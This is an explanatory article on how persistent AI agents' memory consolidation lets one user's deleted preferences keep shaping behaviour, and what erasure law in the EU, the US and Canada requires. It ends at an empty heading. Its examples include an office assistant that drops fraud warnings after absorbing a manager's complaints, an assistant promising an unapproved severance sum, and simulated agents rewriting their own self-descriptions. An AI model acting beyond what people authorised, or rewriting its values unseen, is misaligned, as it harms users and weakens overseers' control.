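# Deletion Requests to AI Agents Whose Memory Shapes Their Values

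## The agent, the person and the deletion request

A persistent agent is an AI system that carries stored state across many sessions. Most such agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text that can write replies and operate other software. Most also keep a long-term memory of notes they write about the people they work with and the jobs those people give them. Data protection law in the European Union and elsewhere lets people demand the erasure of their personal data. In an ordinary database, that means deleting the rows about that person. But a persistent agent may have summarised what the person told it, merged the summary with what other people told it, and then used the result to make decisions for months.

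Agents without a lasting memory barely raise the problem. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls them episodic because they take a task, return a result and reset, so they lose everybody's data at the end of every job. It defines an agent as persistent if it keeps its identity across restarts, owns lasting state that it can change, and uses that state in later actions. Running time doesn't matter, so an assistant that runs once a day is persistent if yesterday's notes affect what it does today. A chatbot that runs around the clock but resets between requests is not persistent, and neither is a system that only looks things up in a fixed library, since it writes nothing back.

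### Where an agent keeps its state

Information from a conversation is held most immediately in the model's context window, the text it can work from at one time, which includes messages, documents and tool results. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software replaces older turns with a summary that the model writes. The software also caches the numbers the model has computed for text it has already read, to save computing them again. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts the summaries, the cache and the agent's unfinished plans as part of its state, because each can carry a trace of a message after the message is gone.

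The agent's memory store persists after a conversation ends. It holds source records, which the agent received from outside, such as a user's message or a document. It also holds derived memories, which the agent wrote from source records or earlier memories. These can be text, profile entries or vectors (lists of numbers that let software search by meaning). *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes the usual loop. When new messages arrive, the software searches the store for related memories and gives the messages and memories to a language model, which writes new memories: extracted facts, updates to older facts, and session summaries. Later searches retrieve these memories, and the model writes more from them. In one run on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, the model wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns of dialogue.

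Many agents also load a self-description file, a short text about how the agent should behave, into every session. In OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, this file is called SOUL.md. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* offers a ready-made prompt instructing the agent to rewrite the file so that the agent takes firm positions, stops hedging and gives short answers. Systems differ in who writes the file. In Hermes Agent, a similar system, the user writes SOUL.md, while the agent writes a separate profile of the user's preferences and expectations, according to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* Both files are added to the model's instructions when a session starts.

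Finally, there are the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds to any text. Ordinary use doesn't change them, but a developer can later train the model on people's conversations with it.

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) ranks such layers by how well people can inspect and reverse them. Anyone can read a self-description file, compare versions and restore an old one. A reviewer can also read a memory store, but reading an entry does not show how strongly it will affect a later decision. With weights, the reviewer can only test what the model does. Tallam's scores for the layers are illustrative, not measured, but the ordering is plausible without them.

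### Consolidation

Consolidation turns many memories into fewer, more general ones by summarising, merging or abstracting them. Without it, memory stores fill up with duplicates and stale entries.

OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* describes a background process, called "dreaming", that consolidates the agent's memory. While working, the agent appends observations to a dated note. A fixed rule later ranks the candidates by criteria that include how often the agent has recalled them and whether they came up on several different days. A language model then receives the candidates that pass the thresholds, along with the current long-term memory file. It writes a revised file, merging duplicates and retiring entries that newer ones have replaced. Preferences go into a user profile as commands ("Always", "Never", "Prefer") rather than as reports of what someone said. Repetition helps an entry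 pass this filter, so a complaint that a person makes every week for months has a good chance of reaching long-term memory.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells a comparable process to developers. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a job that reads an existing memory store and up to 100 past session transcripts, then writes a new store. The job leaves the old store unchanged, so the developer can compare the two and discard a bad result, but this also leaves a second copy of whatever both contain. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* lists "preferences shared across a team" among the patterns the process can bring out.

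A derived memory's fan-in is the number of source records behind it, which may be a single message or hundreds. Each consolidation step raises the fan-in and moves the text further from anything a particular person wrote. In *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) warn that the resulting abstractions can overgeneralise from passing evidence, and that a claim in a user's profile may stay active after the exchange that supported it is gone.

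### Values as behaviour

An agent's values, in the behavioural sense, are how it ranks its options and how much weight it gives to considerations such as speed and caution. This definition applies whether or not the agent has inner experience. A value change is a lasting shift in that pattern across tasks. For example, an assistant's values have changed if it starts skipping warnings about payments, contracts and software updates for users who never asked it to, but not if it skips one warning because one user is in a hurry.

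Tallam's experiment offers one way to measure an agent's values. The agent faced five workplace decisions, including whether to release a security patch on incomplete information, how to handle a suspicious payment and whether to approve a vendor contract. A second model graded each answer on how strongly it favoured immediate action, how thorough it was and how well it acknowledged missing information. Grades from a model are rough, but they make claims about an agent's values testable.

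Instructions about style are hard to separate from those that shape values. "Keep it short" is about wording, but an assistant limited to three sentences has to leave something out, and that could be a caveat about a risk.

### Dana and the office assistant

Dana is a fictional operations manager at a company whose staff share one AI assistant. The assistant checks supplier invoices, drafts messages to customers and schedules software updates. For months, Dana presses it to be fast and drop the caveats.

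1. In March Dana types: "Stop listing everything that could go wrong. Yes or no." This is a source record.
2. The assistant writes a note: "Dana wants quick answers without caveats." Over the following months it writes many more like it. These are derived memories.
3. Consolidation merges the notes into a general rule: "Prefer quick, decisive answers. Leave out caveats." Dana's name drops out.
4. In October Omar, in accounts, asks about an invoice with new bank details. The assistant tells him to pay it. In January it would have told him to ring the supplier first.

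In November Dana leaves the company and asks it to erase her personal data. Her contribution is everything she put into the agent, including her messages, her feedback on its answers, her corrections and the documents she uploaded.

Products already on sale come close to this arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) announced an assistant for the workplace chat service Slack, in which one Claude serves everybody in a channel and builds up context over time. Anthropic's sample instructions for users include telling Claude to remember, for the whole channel, to keep replies to three sentences unless someone asks for detail. Anthropic says that anyone in a channel can read and change Claude's memory there, so one person can set how the assistant answers everyone else. OpenClaw's default design would stop Dana at the third step. It treats group-chat remarks by anyone other than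 the agent's owner as untrusted, and its rules bar untrusted content from long-term memory however often the agent recalls it. Whether someone like Dana can reshape an assistant depends a good deal on who the software allows to write to the shared memory.

### What can remain

The company could respond to Dana in different ways that sound similar. It could delete only her messages, or also delete the notes and the rule that the assistant wrote from them. Or it could try to undo the effect on the advice Omar gets.

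Deleting only the messages leaves content residue, which is deleted information that someone can still read or reconstruct somewhere in the system. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), a test suite for agent memory, includes a simple case. An agent stores a user's message containing a secret code and later writes a summary that repeats the code. After the message is deleted, the summary is still readable in a later session. The note "Dana wants quick answers without caveats" is the same kind of residue. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore defines the unit of forgetting as the record and every descendant that the operator can find, and calls for a separate check on copies, summaries and rules.

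Behavioural residue is an effect of deleted information on the agent's choices, whether or not anyone can still read the information. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes content from behaviour, and adds a category for summaries and skills from which someone could rebuild what the operator deleted. Content and behavioural residue can occur separately. An old backup that no session loads may hold all of Dana's messages without affecting the agent's choices. The general rule shapes every answer, though it names nobody and discloses almost nothing about Dana.

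Yao and colleagues isolated the behavioural kind in an experiment. An agent had to choose between two nearly equivalent providers after a user had ruled one of them out and then revoked that preference. Agents that had never seen the preference avoided the provider in 32 per cent of episodes. Agents whose stored memory record was deleted, with the rest of the session left untouched, avoided it in 100 per cent and never mentioned the reason. The test was small, with 30 preferences and each pair of providers shown in both orders, and it covered single sessions, not months of accumulated notes. It still shows that a search of an agent's output can find no trace of a deleted preference while the agent's decision remains unchanged.

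### The counterfactual standard

The 32 per cent matters as much as the 100 per cent because an agent that avoids a provider may be acting on a deleted preference or might have avoided that provider anyway. Only a comparison with an agent that never had the preference can distinguish the two. The counterfactual standard generalises this comparison by stating that, after deletion, the agent should behave as if it had never received the data.

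Yao and colleagues define exact deletion by comparison with a twin agent that has the same history minus the deleted item. Let R be the real agent's state, z the deleted item and R⁻ᶻ the twin's state. A deletion procedure U is exact if U(R, z) = R⁻ᶻ. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, in which case the probabilities of the agent's possible next actions must match the twin's to within a margin ε. For weights, Xu and colleagues use a model retrained without the person's data as the reference. Training is also random, so an exact method must reproduce the whole distribution of models that retraining could yield. Giving the same answers as a retrained model on a list of test prompts does not prove that a method is exact.

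A deletion can meet the standard without making the assistant cautious. If enough of Dana's colleagues also asked for speed, the twin is quick too, and a correct deletion changes the assistant little. The company cannot meet the standard by wiping everything, because the twin still has what the colleagues contributed. An exact deletion would also remove any good influence Dana had, such as teaching the assistant to catch duplicate invoices.

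The definition also has a gap when an office shares an assistant. Yao and colleagues remove only the deleted item and hold every later input fixed. But Omar wrote his later messages to an assistant that had already stopped warning him, and he would have written different ones to the twin. Yao and colleagues accept that their method does not cover human turns that would have differed. The company can hope to approximate the assistant that would have resulted from everything the office actually sent except Dana's contribution, but it cannot reconstruct what would have happened if Dana had never written anything.

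### One person, a shared memory, a trained model

An agent that serves one person is the easiest case. If that person wants everything gone, the operator can delete the whole store and the self-description file and start again, and the twin is little more than a fresh installation. Deletion is harder when the person wants to withdraw one preference and keep the rest, or when the request comes from someone else whose emails the agent has read.

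Resetting a shared memory deletes other people's contributions. According to Anthropic's *What is Claude Tag?*, Claude Tag keeps its memory by channel and by workspace, and administrators can view, edit and delete it. Those units correspond to teams, so if the company deleted the memory of Dana's channel, her colleagues would lose their contributions too. The rule would also remain in effect if it had reached the workspace's memory, which private channels inherit. Direct messages to Claude run on the employee's own account, so the same person can have both a personal assistant and a shared one in Slack.

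A model trained on many people's conversations has no separate entry for Dana's contribution, because training repeatedly adjusts the same weights for everyone's text. Retraining without her data would meet the standard but, as Xu and colleagues note, is often infeasible. Any effect her data had would reach everyone who uses the model, including people with no connection to her employer. A single request can also span more than one of these settings. If the assistant's provider trains its next model on the office's conversations, Dana's contribution ends up in that model's weights as well as in the memory store, and her employer can edit only the memory store.

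## What data protection law requires to be erased

If Dana's employer is in the European Union, her request falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects personal data, defined as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Her old messages clearly qualify, but the rule that now shapes Omar's advice might not, since it doesn't mention her. The closest EU judgments concern a trainee accountant's exam script and comments from a failed bank's shareholders, so applying them to an agent's memory requires some arguing by analogy.

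### The right to erasure in Article 17

Article 17, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, entitles people to have a controller erase personal data concerning them if at least one of six grounds applies. The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data. The grounds are:

- The controller no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for.
- The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis for using the data.
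- The person objects, and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds to continue. An objection to direct marketing always succeeds.
- The controller processed the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law requires the controller to erase them.
- An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

Withdrawing consent rarely helps an employee. Workers can't easily refuse their employer, so employers seldom rely on consent. They tend to rely instead on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires them to weigh their interests against the worker's. Dana would do better to argue that the company no longer needs her preferences now that she has left, or to object to its use of them.

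She might also argue that the processing was unlawful from the start. The national data protection authorities sit on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), whose *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) lists factors for weighing the interests involved. They include whether people knew that a model would adapt to what they told it, and whether the adaptation affects only their own service or everybody's. An employer that never told its staff that their habits could become a company-wide rule would have a weak case on both.

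Article 17(3) lets the controller refuse as far as it needs the data for any of the following:

- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation under EU or national law, or a public task
- public health
- archiving, research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair
- legal claims

The company may have to keep Dana's invoice approvals for the tax authorities, but it would struggle to use the same reason to justify keeping a message that told the assistant to stop listing risks.

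Under Article 12, the company has one month to tell Dana what it has done or why it refuses, and can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous. Article 19 requires it to tell everyone it disclosed the data to about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If it made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps under Article 17(2) to tell other controllers that Dana wants links and copies erased. An agent that shares notes with other software can disclose data to many recipients that no one at the company chose.

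The GDPR doesn't define erasure. The EU's Court of Justice once described erasing an exam script as destroying it, but controllers have met the duty by doing less than that. Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* notes that anonymising data, purging them or delisting them from search results can each count as erasure, depending on the case. Anonymisation matters here because consolidation often strips out names as a by-product. Article 17 contains nothing like the counterfactual standard, since it obliges the controller to erase data but has no provision about what those data have already caused.

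### Who has to answer

Dana's employer decides what the office assistant is for and who can write to its memory, so the employer is the controller. The firm that hosts the assistant is normally a processor, which handles data on the employer's instructions and has to help the employer answer requests. If the host also uses the conversations to train models for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that training, and Dana may need to send it a second request. When someone subscribes privately to a hosted assistant, the provider is usually the controller.

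The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity. A man who runs OpenClaw on his own computer to manage the family calendar doesn't have to erase anyone's data under it, even if the agent has pages of notes on the neighbours. But the exemption is narrow. In *Ryneš* (2014) the Court of Justice refused it to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. Anyone who uses a home agent for freelance work is also a controller. The exemption doesn't cover companies that supply the means of processing, so if the home agent sends its text to a hosted model, the model's provider has its own duties for that text.

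A person whom a user mentions has the same right to erasure as the user. Say Dana told the assistant that Omar is slow with invoices because of an illness. Omar can ask the company to erase that, although he never typed it. Because he never consented to the storage, he has no consent to withdraw, so he would have to object or argue that the company had no right to store the information. He may not know that the note exists, and the company has to find him in free text that may use only a first name or a nickname. If the company can show that it can't identify the person asking, Article 11 releases it from most requests until that person supplies more information.

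### Dana's messages

The messages meet both parts of the definition. The company stores them under Dana's account, so she is identifiable. They also relate to her, even though "Stop listing everything that could go wrong" is an instruction and contains no facts about her life.

The authority for that is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments on whether they should get compensation. It replaced their names with codes and sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, found that the agency should have told people about the transfer. Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) reports that the Court ruled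 that personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who hold them. Dana's view of how an assistant should answer is such an opinion.

The Court also ruled that coded data are not always personal data for a recipient who cannot link them to names. They remained personal data for the SRB, which held the key. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, describes this as a "relative approach", in which the same text can be personal data for one organisation but not for another. Messages that replace "Dana" with "user 17" are therefore still personal data for a company with a staff directory. They might not be for an outside contractor who sees only the coded messages, although people easily reveal who they are in free text.

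### Summaries and inferences about Dana

The note "Dana wants quick answers without caveats" can be Dana's personal data even though the assistant wrote it. The Court of Justice settled most of this point in *Nowak* (2017), where a trainee accountant in Ireland had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data about him. Personal data can include opinions and assessments, and information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person.

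The assistant's note meets all three alternatives, and any one would be enough. It describes Dana, the assistant uses it to decide how to treat her, and it changes the answers she gets. Even if the note were wrong, it would still be personal data. If the assistant had concluded that Dana doesn't care about risk, when she was actually tired of reading the same warning every morning, she could demand a correction as well as erasure.

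How the agent stores the note makes no difference either. According to the EDPB's opinion, information can relate to someone even when a machine-readable encoding hides the connection, so a vector computed from the note needs to be erased along with the text. Loomba and Leong (2026) conclude in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that saved memory is usually kept in searchable storage, and so may be subject to the same access, correction and deletion duties as a conventional database.

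*Nowak* also complicates shared notes, because the Court found that the examiner's comments were information about the examiner too. "Dana says Omar is slow with invoices" is likewise about both Dana and Omar. If only Dana asks for the note to be deleted, the company may have to remove the reference to her and leave the rest, provided it has a lawful reason to keep a remark about Omar.

### The general rule

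"Prefer quick, decisive answers. Leave out caveats." This is where the law becomes uncertain. There are two ways to read it.

On the broad reading, the rule is still Dana's opinion after her name is removed. If opinions necessarily relate to their authors, removing the name affects only whether anyone can identify her, and the company often can. Dated notes, old versions of the memory file and system logs may show that the rule grew out of her complaints, and colleagues in a small office may know whose rule it is. The GDPR counts all the means of identification that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so the rule would be coded personal data, much like the SRB's comments before the SRB shared them. The purpose of the right to erasure also supports this reading. Writing about Canadian law, Pandya argues in *Delete Means Delete?* that privacy law protects people's control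 over how organisations use their information, and that deleting a record doesn't restore control while the system still relies on what it learned from it.

The narrow reading starts from the words "concerning him or her". The rule concerns how an assistant should answer. Its content reveals nothing about Dana, the company doesn't use it to assess or treat her, and it now affects Omar. An earlier Court of Justice judgment, *YS* (2014), supports this reading. It held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data about the applicant, although the facts it drew on were. Causing a rule to be written also doesn't make someone its subject. Few people would think that an employee who suggested the expenses policy could have it erased when she leaves.

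The narrow reading looks stronger for a generic rule drawn from many people's messages. The broad reading becomes stronger as the number of people behind the rule falls towards one, or if the wording points to a particular person. The rule "the operations manager doesn't need warnings" identifies Dana by her job, so the company should treat it like the notes.

Even the broad reading may not restore Omar's warnings. If anonymisation counts as erasure, the company could erase the personal data by destroying the logs and old versions that connect the rule to Dana, but keep the rule and leave the assistant's behaviour unchanged. To have the rule deleted, Dana would have to show that such anonymisation is impossible, or that an authority should order more than anonymisation because the company broke the law in the first place.

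This gives operators an awkward incentive not to track where memories came from. A provenance graph, which records the memories an agent had in view when it wrote each new one, would help an operator find everything that came from Dana. But it would also tie the rule to her and strengthen her claim to have it erased. An operator without such a graph can more plausibly say that the rule is anonymous, and Article 11 doesn't oblige it to keep identifying information merely to comply with the GDPR. The duty to demonstrate compliance is a reason to keep such records, but probably not a strong enough one to make a company build a provenance graph it didn't already want.

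### Changed weights

If the provider has trained a model on Dana's conversations, the dispute is about whether the model contains personal data at all.

In July 2024, the Hamburg data protection authority published the best-known argument that language models don't store personal data. It reasoned that a model breaks text into fragments and stores mathematical relations between them, and that neither the fragments nor the relations are information about an identifiable person. Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation* explains that, on this view, people can seek deletion of an AI system's inputs and outputs, but storing the model isn't processing of personal data. Hamburg also held that unlawful training doesn't automatically affect the use of the finished model, but datenrecht.ch notes that other authorities disagree.

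The EDPB rejected the general version of this claim five months later. It accepted that a model doesn't normally contain records that someone could pick out. But training can leave personal data "absorbed" in the weights, and researchers have extracted such data from some models. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone obtaining personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, whether by extracting it directly from the model or by querying the model, on purpose or by accident. National authorities decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, considering the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. They may apply different standards to a public model and one that only employees can access.

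The EDPB's position fits the facts better. Some models reproduce passages from their training data, and it is hard to see how a model could print someone's phone number without in some sense holding it. Hamburg's position would still be right about many people, whose few messages leave nothing that anyone could recover, but the EDPB's approach requires the developer to produce evidence of this. That evidence includes attempts to make the model repeat its training data or to infer whose data was in it, and the EDPB warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test.

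If a model fails and its developer broke the law, an authority can order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset or, where that isn't possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. The authority can consider less drastic fixes, such as retraining. People whose data the developer processed unlawfully can also request deletion under Article 17. Where a developer relies on legitimate interests, the EDPB lists techniques that remove or suppress personal data after training among the safeguards that go beyond what the law already requires and can help the developer pass the balancing test. Leiden Law Blog doubts whether approximate removal would count as complete erasure, and observes that companies have turned to filtering personal data out of the model's answers, which leaves the data in the model.

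Both the Hamburg view and the EDPB's test concern content residue. Suppose training on Dana's conversations made a model a little brisker with everyone, but nobody can recover anything she wrote. Under the EDPB's test, that model is anonymous with respect to her. If it is anonymous for everyone else too, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the EDPB holds that this remains so even if the original training was unlawful. The opinion gives one example where a model's behaviour is itself information about a person, a model trained on someone's voice recordings to mimic that person's voice. An assistant trained to answer as Dana would have answered comes close to that example, but one that has only picked up her impatience doesn't.

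### How well controllers erase data now

In 2025, 32 data protection authorities used a questionnaire to examine how organisations handle erasure requests, and 764 controllers responded. Nine authorities opened or continued formal investigations, while the other 23 gathered facts. The EDPB published the results in February 2026. Matheson's *EDPB Publishes CEF Report on the Right to Erasure* gives the overall level of compliance as "average". Practice may be worse, because organisations tend to rate themselves favourably on questionnaires.

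Few of the problems had anything to do with AI, but three of them would be worse in an agent.

Reed Smith's *EDPB report on the right to erasure* says that half of the responding authorities raised concerns about controllers with no specific procedure for backups. Some controllers never delete anything from a backup and have nothing to stop deleted data from returning when they restore one. In an ordinary database, an old address might reappear. If Dana's company restored an old copy of the assistant's memory, the assistant would start following her rule again.

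Retention periods were another difficulty. One controller couldn't work out how long it needed each kind of data, so it applied the longest period to all of them. The controller of an AI agent may be tempted to do the same, because the agent's memory mixes preferences, invoices and gossip in the same file.

Many controllers also anonymise data instead of deleting it, and authorities found that much of this anonymisation was weak or only replaced names with codes. An agent that drops Dana's name while merging notes does something similar, and nobody checks whether she can still be identified.

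Controllers also misused the exceptions in Article 17(3), sometimes assuming that the "legal obligation" exception applied automatically. Enforcement has been light in places. Matheson reports that the Irish authority had received more than 3,000 erasure complaints since 2018 but had taken no enforcement action on erasure when the EDPB compiled its report.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

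The amendments to the GDPR that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, are not law. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that Parliament expects to settle its own position in February. The institutions cannot negotiate a final text until Parliament has done so.

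The most important proposal for agent memory was the Commission's change to the definition of personal data. CED's *Digital Omnibus on GDPR* (2026), a briefing from the Council of European Dentists, reproduces the wording. Information would not be personal for an organisation that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if another organisation could. A firm that stores coded memories for other companies' agents could then have claimed to hold no personal data. *EDPS v SRB* already goes some way in that direction, but EDPB and EDPS (2026) objected that the amendment departed from the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept. The member states agreed with them, and according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Council of the EU kept the existing definition and added provisions on pseudonymisation (replacing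 names with codes).

Another proposal deals with sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, that ends up in an AI system by accident. A developer that found such data would have to remove them. If removal took "disproportionate effort", such as re-engineering the model, the developer could instead leave the data in place and stop the model from using them in its answers or disclosing them. EU law would then expressly accept suppression in place of deletion for the most sensitive category of data. The Council's position also allows AI training on sensitive data with new safeguards. An earlier, leaked draft would have taken inferences out of the sensitive category altogether, but the Commission dropped that change before publication, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* notes.

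The Commission also wanted to confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to build and run AI systems, provided that people have an unconditional right to object. At present a controller can reject most objections by showing compelling grounds of its own. An unconditional right would help Dana stop further use of her conversations, but it wouldn't settle whether the rule or the weights are about her, because none of these proposals covers data that have already been used to shape an agent.

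### California, the Federal Trade Commission and Canada

California's Consumer Privacy Act gives residents, including employees, a right to have a business delete personal information that it collected from them. As Loomba and Leong point out, the act treats inferences used to profile someone as personal information, so if Dana lived in California, she could ask to see the note about her. But the assistant wrote the note rather than collecting it from her, so under the statute's wording her deletion right may not cover it. The act also lets a business keep information for internal uses that match what the person would expect. Dana therefore has less protection than under the GDPR, where the right to erasure covers a note about her just as it covers her own words.

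California's legislation goes further than the EU's on AI models. Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, states that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems that can output it. The Hamburg argument therefore fails in California. But California's test, like the EDPB's, is whether the system can output personal information, so it doesn't cover a change in behaviour.

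The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, uses a different test when it orders a company to delete a model. The company must have used the data in question to build the model, but nobody has to show that the data can be recovered from it. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but kept them. Everalbum had to delete the photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. The FTC obtained similar terms from WW, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 over children's data, and from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over facial recognition.

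These orders come closer than anything else in these regimes to reaching behavioural residue, and a company that promised to delete an agent's memories but kept a rule derived from them would be in a position somewhat like Everalbum's. But the orders remove a whole model, including everyone's lawful contributions, rather than just one person's. They are also remedies for wrongdoing by the company, and Dana couldn't demand one. Because these companies settled, the cases never tested how far the FTC's power extends.

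Canada's federal private-sector privacy law has no standalone right to erasure, but it limits how long organisations can keep personal information and relies on consent. Pandya reports that Bill C-36, now before Parliament, would expand deletion rights but does not specify what deletion requires once information has influenced a trained model. Pandya proposes that organisations should take reasonable steps to reduce that influence, stop using the information for future training and be open about what remains. This would bring influence explicitly within the law, but judges would have to decide what "reasonable" means for an effect that, as with Dana's rule, may be hard to attribute to one person.

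### When a legal duty blocks deletion

In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement, and argued that the logs might contain evidence. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them, even when the users had no part in the lawsuit. The order covered consumer accounts but not the enterprise service. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and a district judge rejected the objection in June. The duty to preserve new chats ended that September, though OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved.

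For users in Europe, the order did not fit easily within the exceptions in Article 17(3). The exception for legal obligations covers only EU and member state law, so a US court order doesn't qualify. OpenAI could more plausibly have relied on the exception for legal claims, which isn't limited to European courts but covers only data necessary for the claim. It is at least debatable whether every deleted chat worldwide was necessary for a dispute about newspaper articles.

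A duty to keep data is also narrower than permission to use them. If Dana's company faced a lawsuit over a fraudulent invoice, it might have to preserve her messages and every version of the assistant's memory. It could move copies to an archive open to the lawyers but not to the assistant. According to Matheson, some controllers that lawfully refuse erasure don't keep access to the data restricted. With an AI agent, that failure would let the preserved evidence continue to shape the agent's advice.

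## How one person's words come to shape an agent's values

In March Dana complained about the answers she was getting, and by October her complaint was shaping Omar's answers too. This didn't require a malfunction. The assistant noted a preference, tidied its notes and followed them, as its makers intended. None of this changes the model's weights, though a provider that trains on user feedback could produce the same result by changing them.

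### From a message to a note

Mem0 is a widely used memory system for agents, and its designers have published how it writes. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe four steps:

1. The software takes the newest pair of messages, usually one from the user and the assistant's reply. It adds a running summary of the whole conversation and the ten messages before the pair.
2. A language model reads all of this and writes out candidate facts that seem worth keeping.
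3. For each candidate, the software finds the ten existing memories closest to it in meaning.
4. The model compares the candidate with those memories and adds a new memory, updates an old one, deletes one that the candidate contradicts, or does nothing.

The record of who said something can be lost at the fourth step. *ElasticMem* (2026) reprints the prompt for this step, which asks the model to return an identifier, the text of the memory and the chosen operation, but has no field for the speaker. Unless the software records the author elsewhere, Dana's name is kept only if the model includes it in the text, as in "Dana wants quick answers without caveats". The model could instead write "Prefers quick answers without caveats", which would work just as well in an app with one user but in a shared store wouldn't show whose preference it was.

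The circumstances are lost even earlier, when the model writes the note. Suppose Dana was approving the same routine update for the twelfth time when she snapped at the assistant. A colleague at the next desk would have understood that she meant only that update, but the note contains only the preference. Mem0 searches its extracted facts and not the original conversation, so, as *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) points out, the agent can't later recover anything the model left out.

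The note isn't purely Dana's, either. The model reads the assistant's reply along with her message, so if the assistant answered "Understood, I'll skip the risks from now on", the note may come as much from that promise as from her complaint. Old memories can influence new ones too. *D-Mem* (2026) uses a variant of Mem0 that shows the model the ten most similar existing memories while it extracts facts. If several of those are about brevity, the model could easily turn Omar's "Thanks, nice and short" into another note about brevity. Omar would be the only visible source of that note, although the model might never have written it without Dana's.

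### From notes to a rule

According to *Agent Zero Memory*, Mem0 keeps no record of the old text when it updates or deletes a memory. If Omar's thank-you led the model to change "Dana wants quick answers" to "Staff want quick answers", nobody reading the store could tell that the memory came from one impatient manager and one polite colleague. Chhikara and colleagues also built a version that stores facts as links between people and things, and marks outdated links as invalid instead of removing them. That would let someone trace the memory back to Dana, but it would also preserve what the old link said about her.

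The table shows how Dana's complaint could lose its origin. The last row applies only if the assistant can edit its own self-description.

| Stage | Text in the store | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Message | "Stop listing everything that could go wrong. Yes or no." | Nothing yet |
| Note | "Dana wants quick answers without caveats." | The routine update she was talking about |
| Merged note | "Staff want quick answers without caveats." | Her name, and the fact that it was mostly one person |
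| General rule | "Prefer quick, decisive answers. Leave out caveats." | Any sign that this was somebody's preference |
| Self-description | "I am decisive and I don't hedge." | Any sign that it came from outside |

Merging can also produce claims that no source supports. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues describe an assistant that had read two authorised emails about severance pay, one promising an employee £15,000 and the other promising a second employee £25,000. It summarised them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, which nobody had approved. If the first employee then asked for erasure, the company would find no sentence in the summary that clearly belonged to that employee.

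Repeated rewriting may strengthen a preference as well as blur it. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, imagine a user who says they like mildly spicy food. A summary drops "mildly", the next one says the user loves very spicy food, and the agent ends up recommending ghost pepper wings. They call this semantic drift and define it as

δ = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K))

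where M is the current memory, K is what it ought to mean, E turns a text into a vector and sim measures how closely two vectors point the same way. In practice, the original messages stand in for K. A drift of zero means that the memory still points where the original did. The formula may be too blunt for the example, because sentences that differ only in strength tend to have similar vectors.

If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, then T rewrites add at most Tε. Lam and colleagues propose checking the memory against the original messages every N rewrites, which would keep the error near Nε however long the agent runs, provided each check repairs the memory. But the checks require a permanent log of everything anyone has told the agent, and Dana would ask the company to erase that log first.

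Some agents can rewrite their self-descriptions. In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) put 25 simulated agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, on a grid where they competed for water. Each agent scored its new memories for importance from 1 to 10. When the scores added up to a set threshold, the agent reread its most important memories and could revise its self-description. With the threshold at 40, five agents revised theirs within 40 rounds, on average in round 19. At 150, only one did, in round 35. There was a single run at each setting, so the exact numbers mean little, but they show that an ordinary configuration value can determine how much an agent must absorb before it revises its self-description.

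In a separate set of nine longer runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries to their self-descriptions, 27 of them about not deceiving themselves, a phrase the prompt never used. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." An office assistant could plausibly reach a similar conclusion after months with Dana. Ng and colleagues can't tell whether such lines came from the shortage of water, from a prompt that asked agents to compare their old and current selves, or from the model's earlier training.

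### Memory laundering

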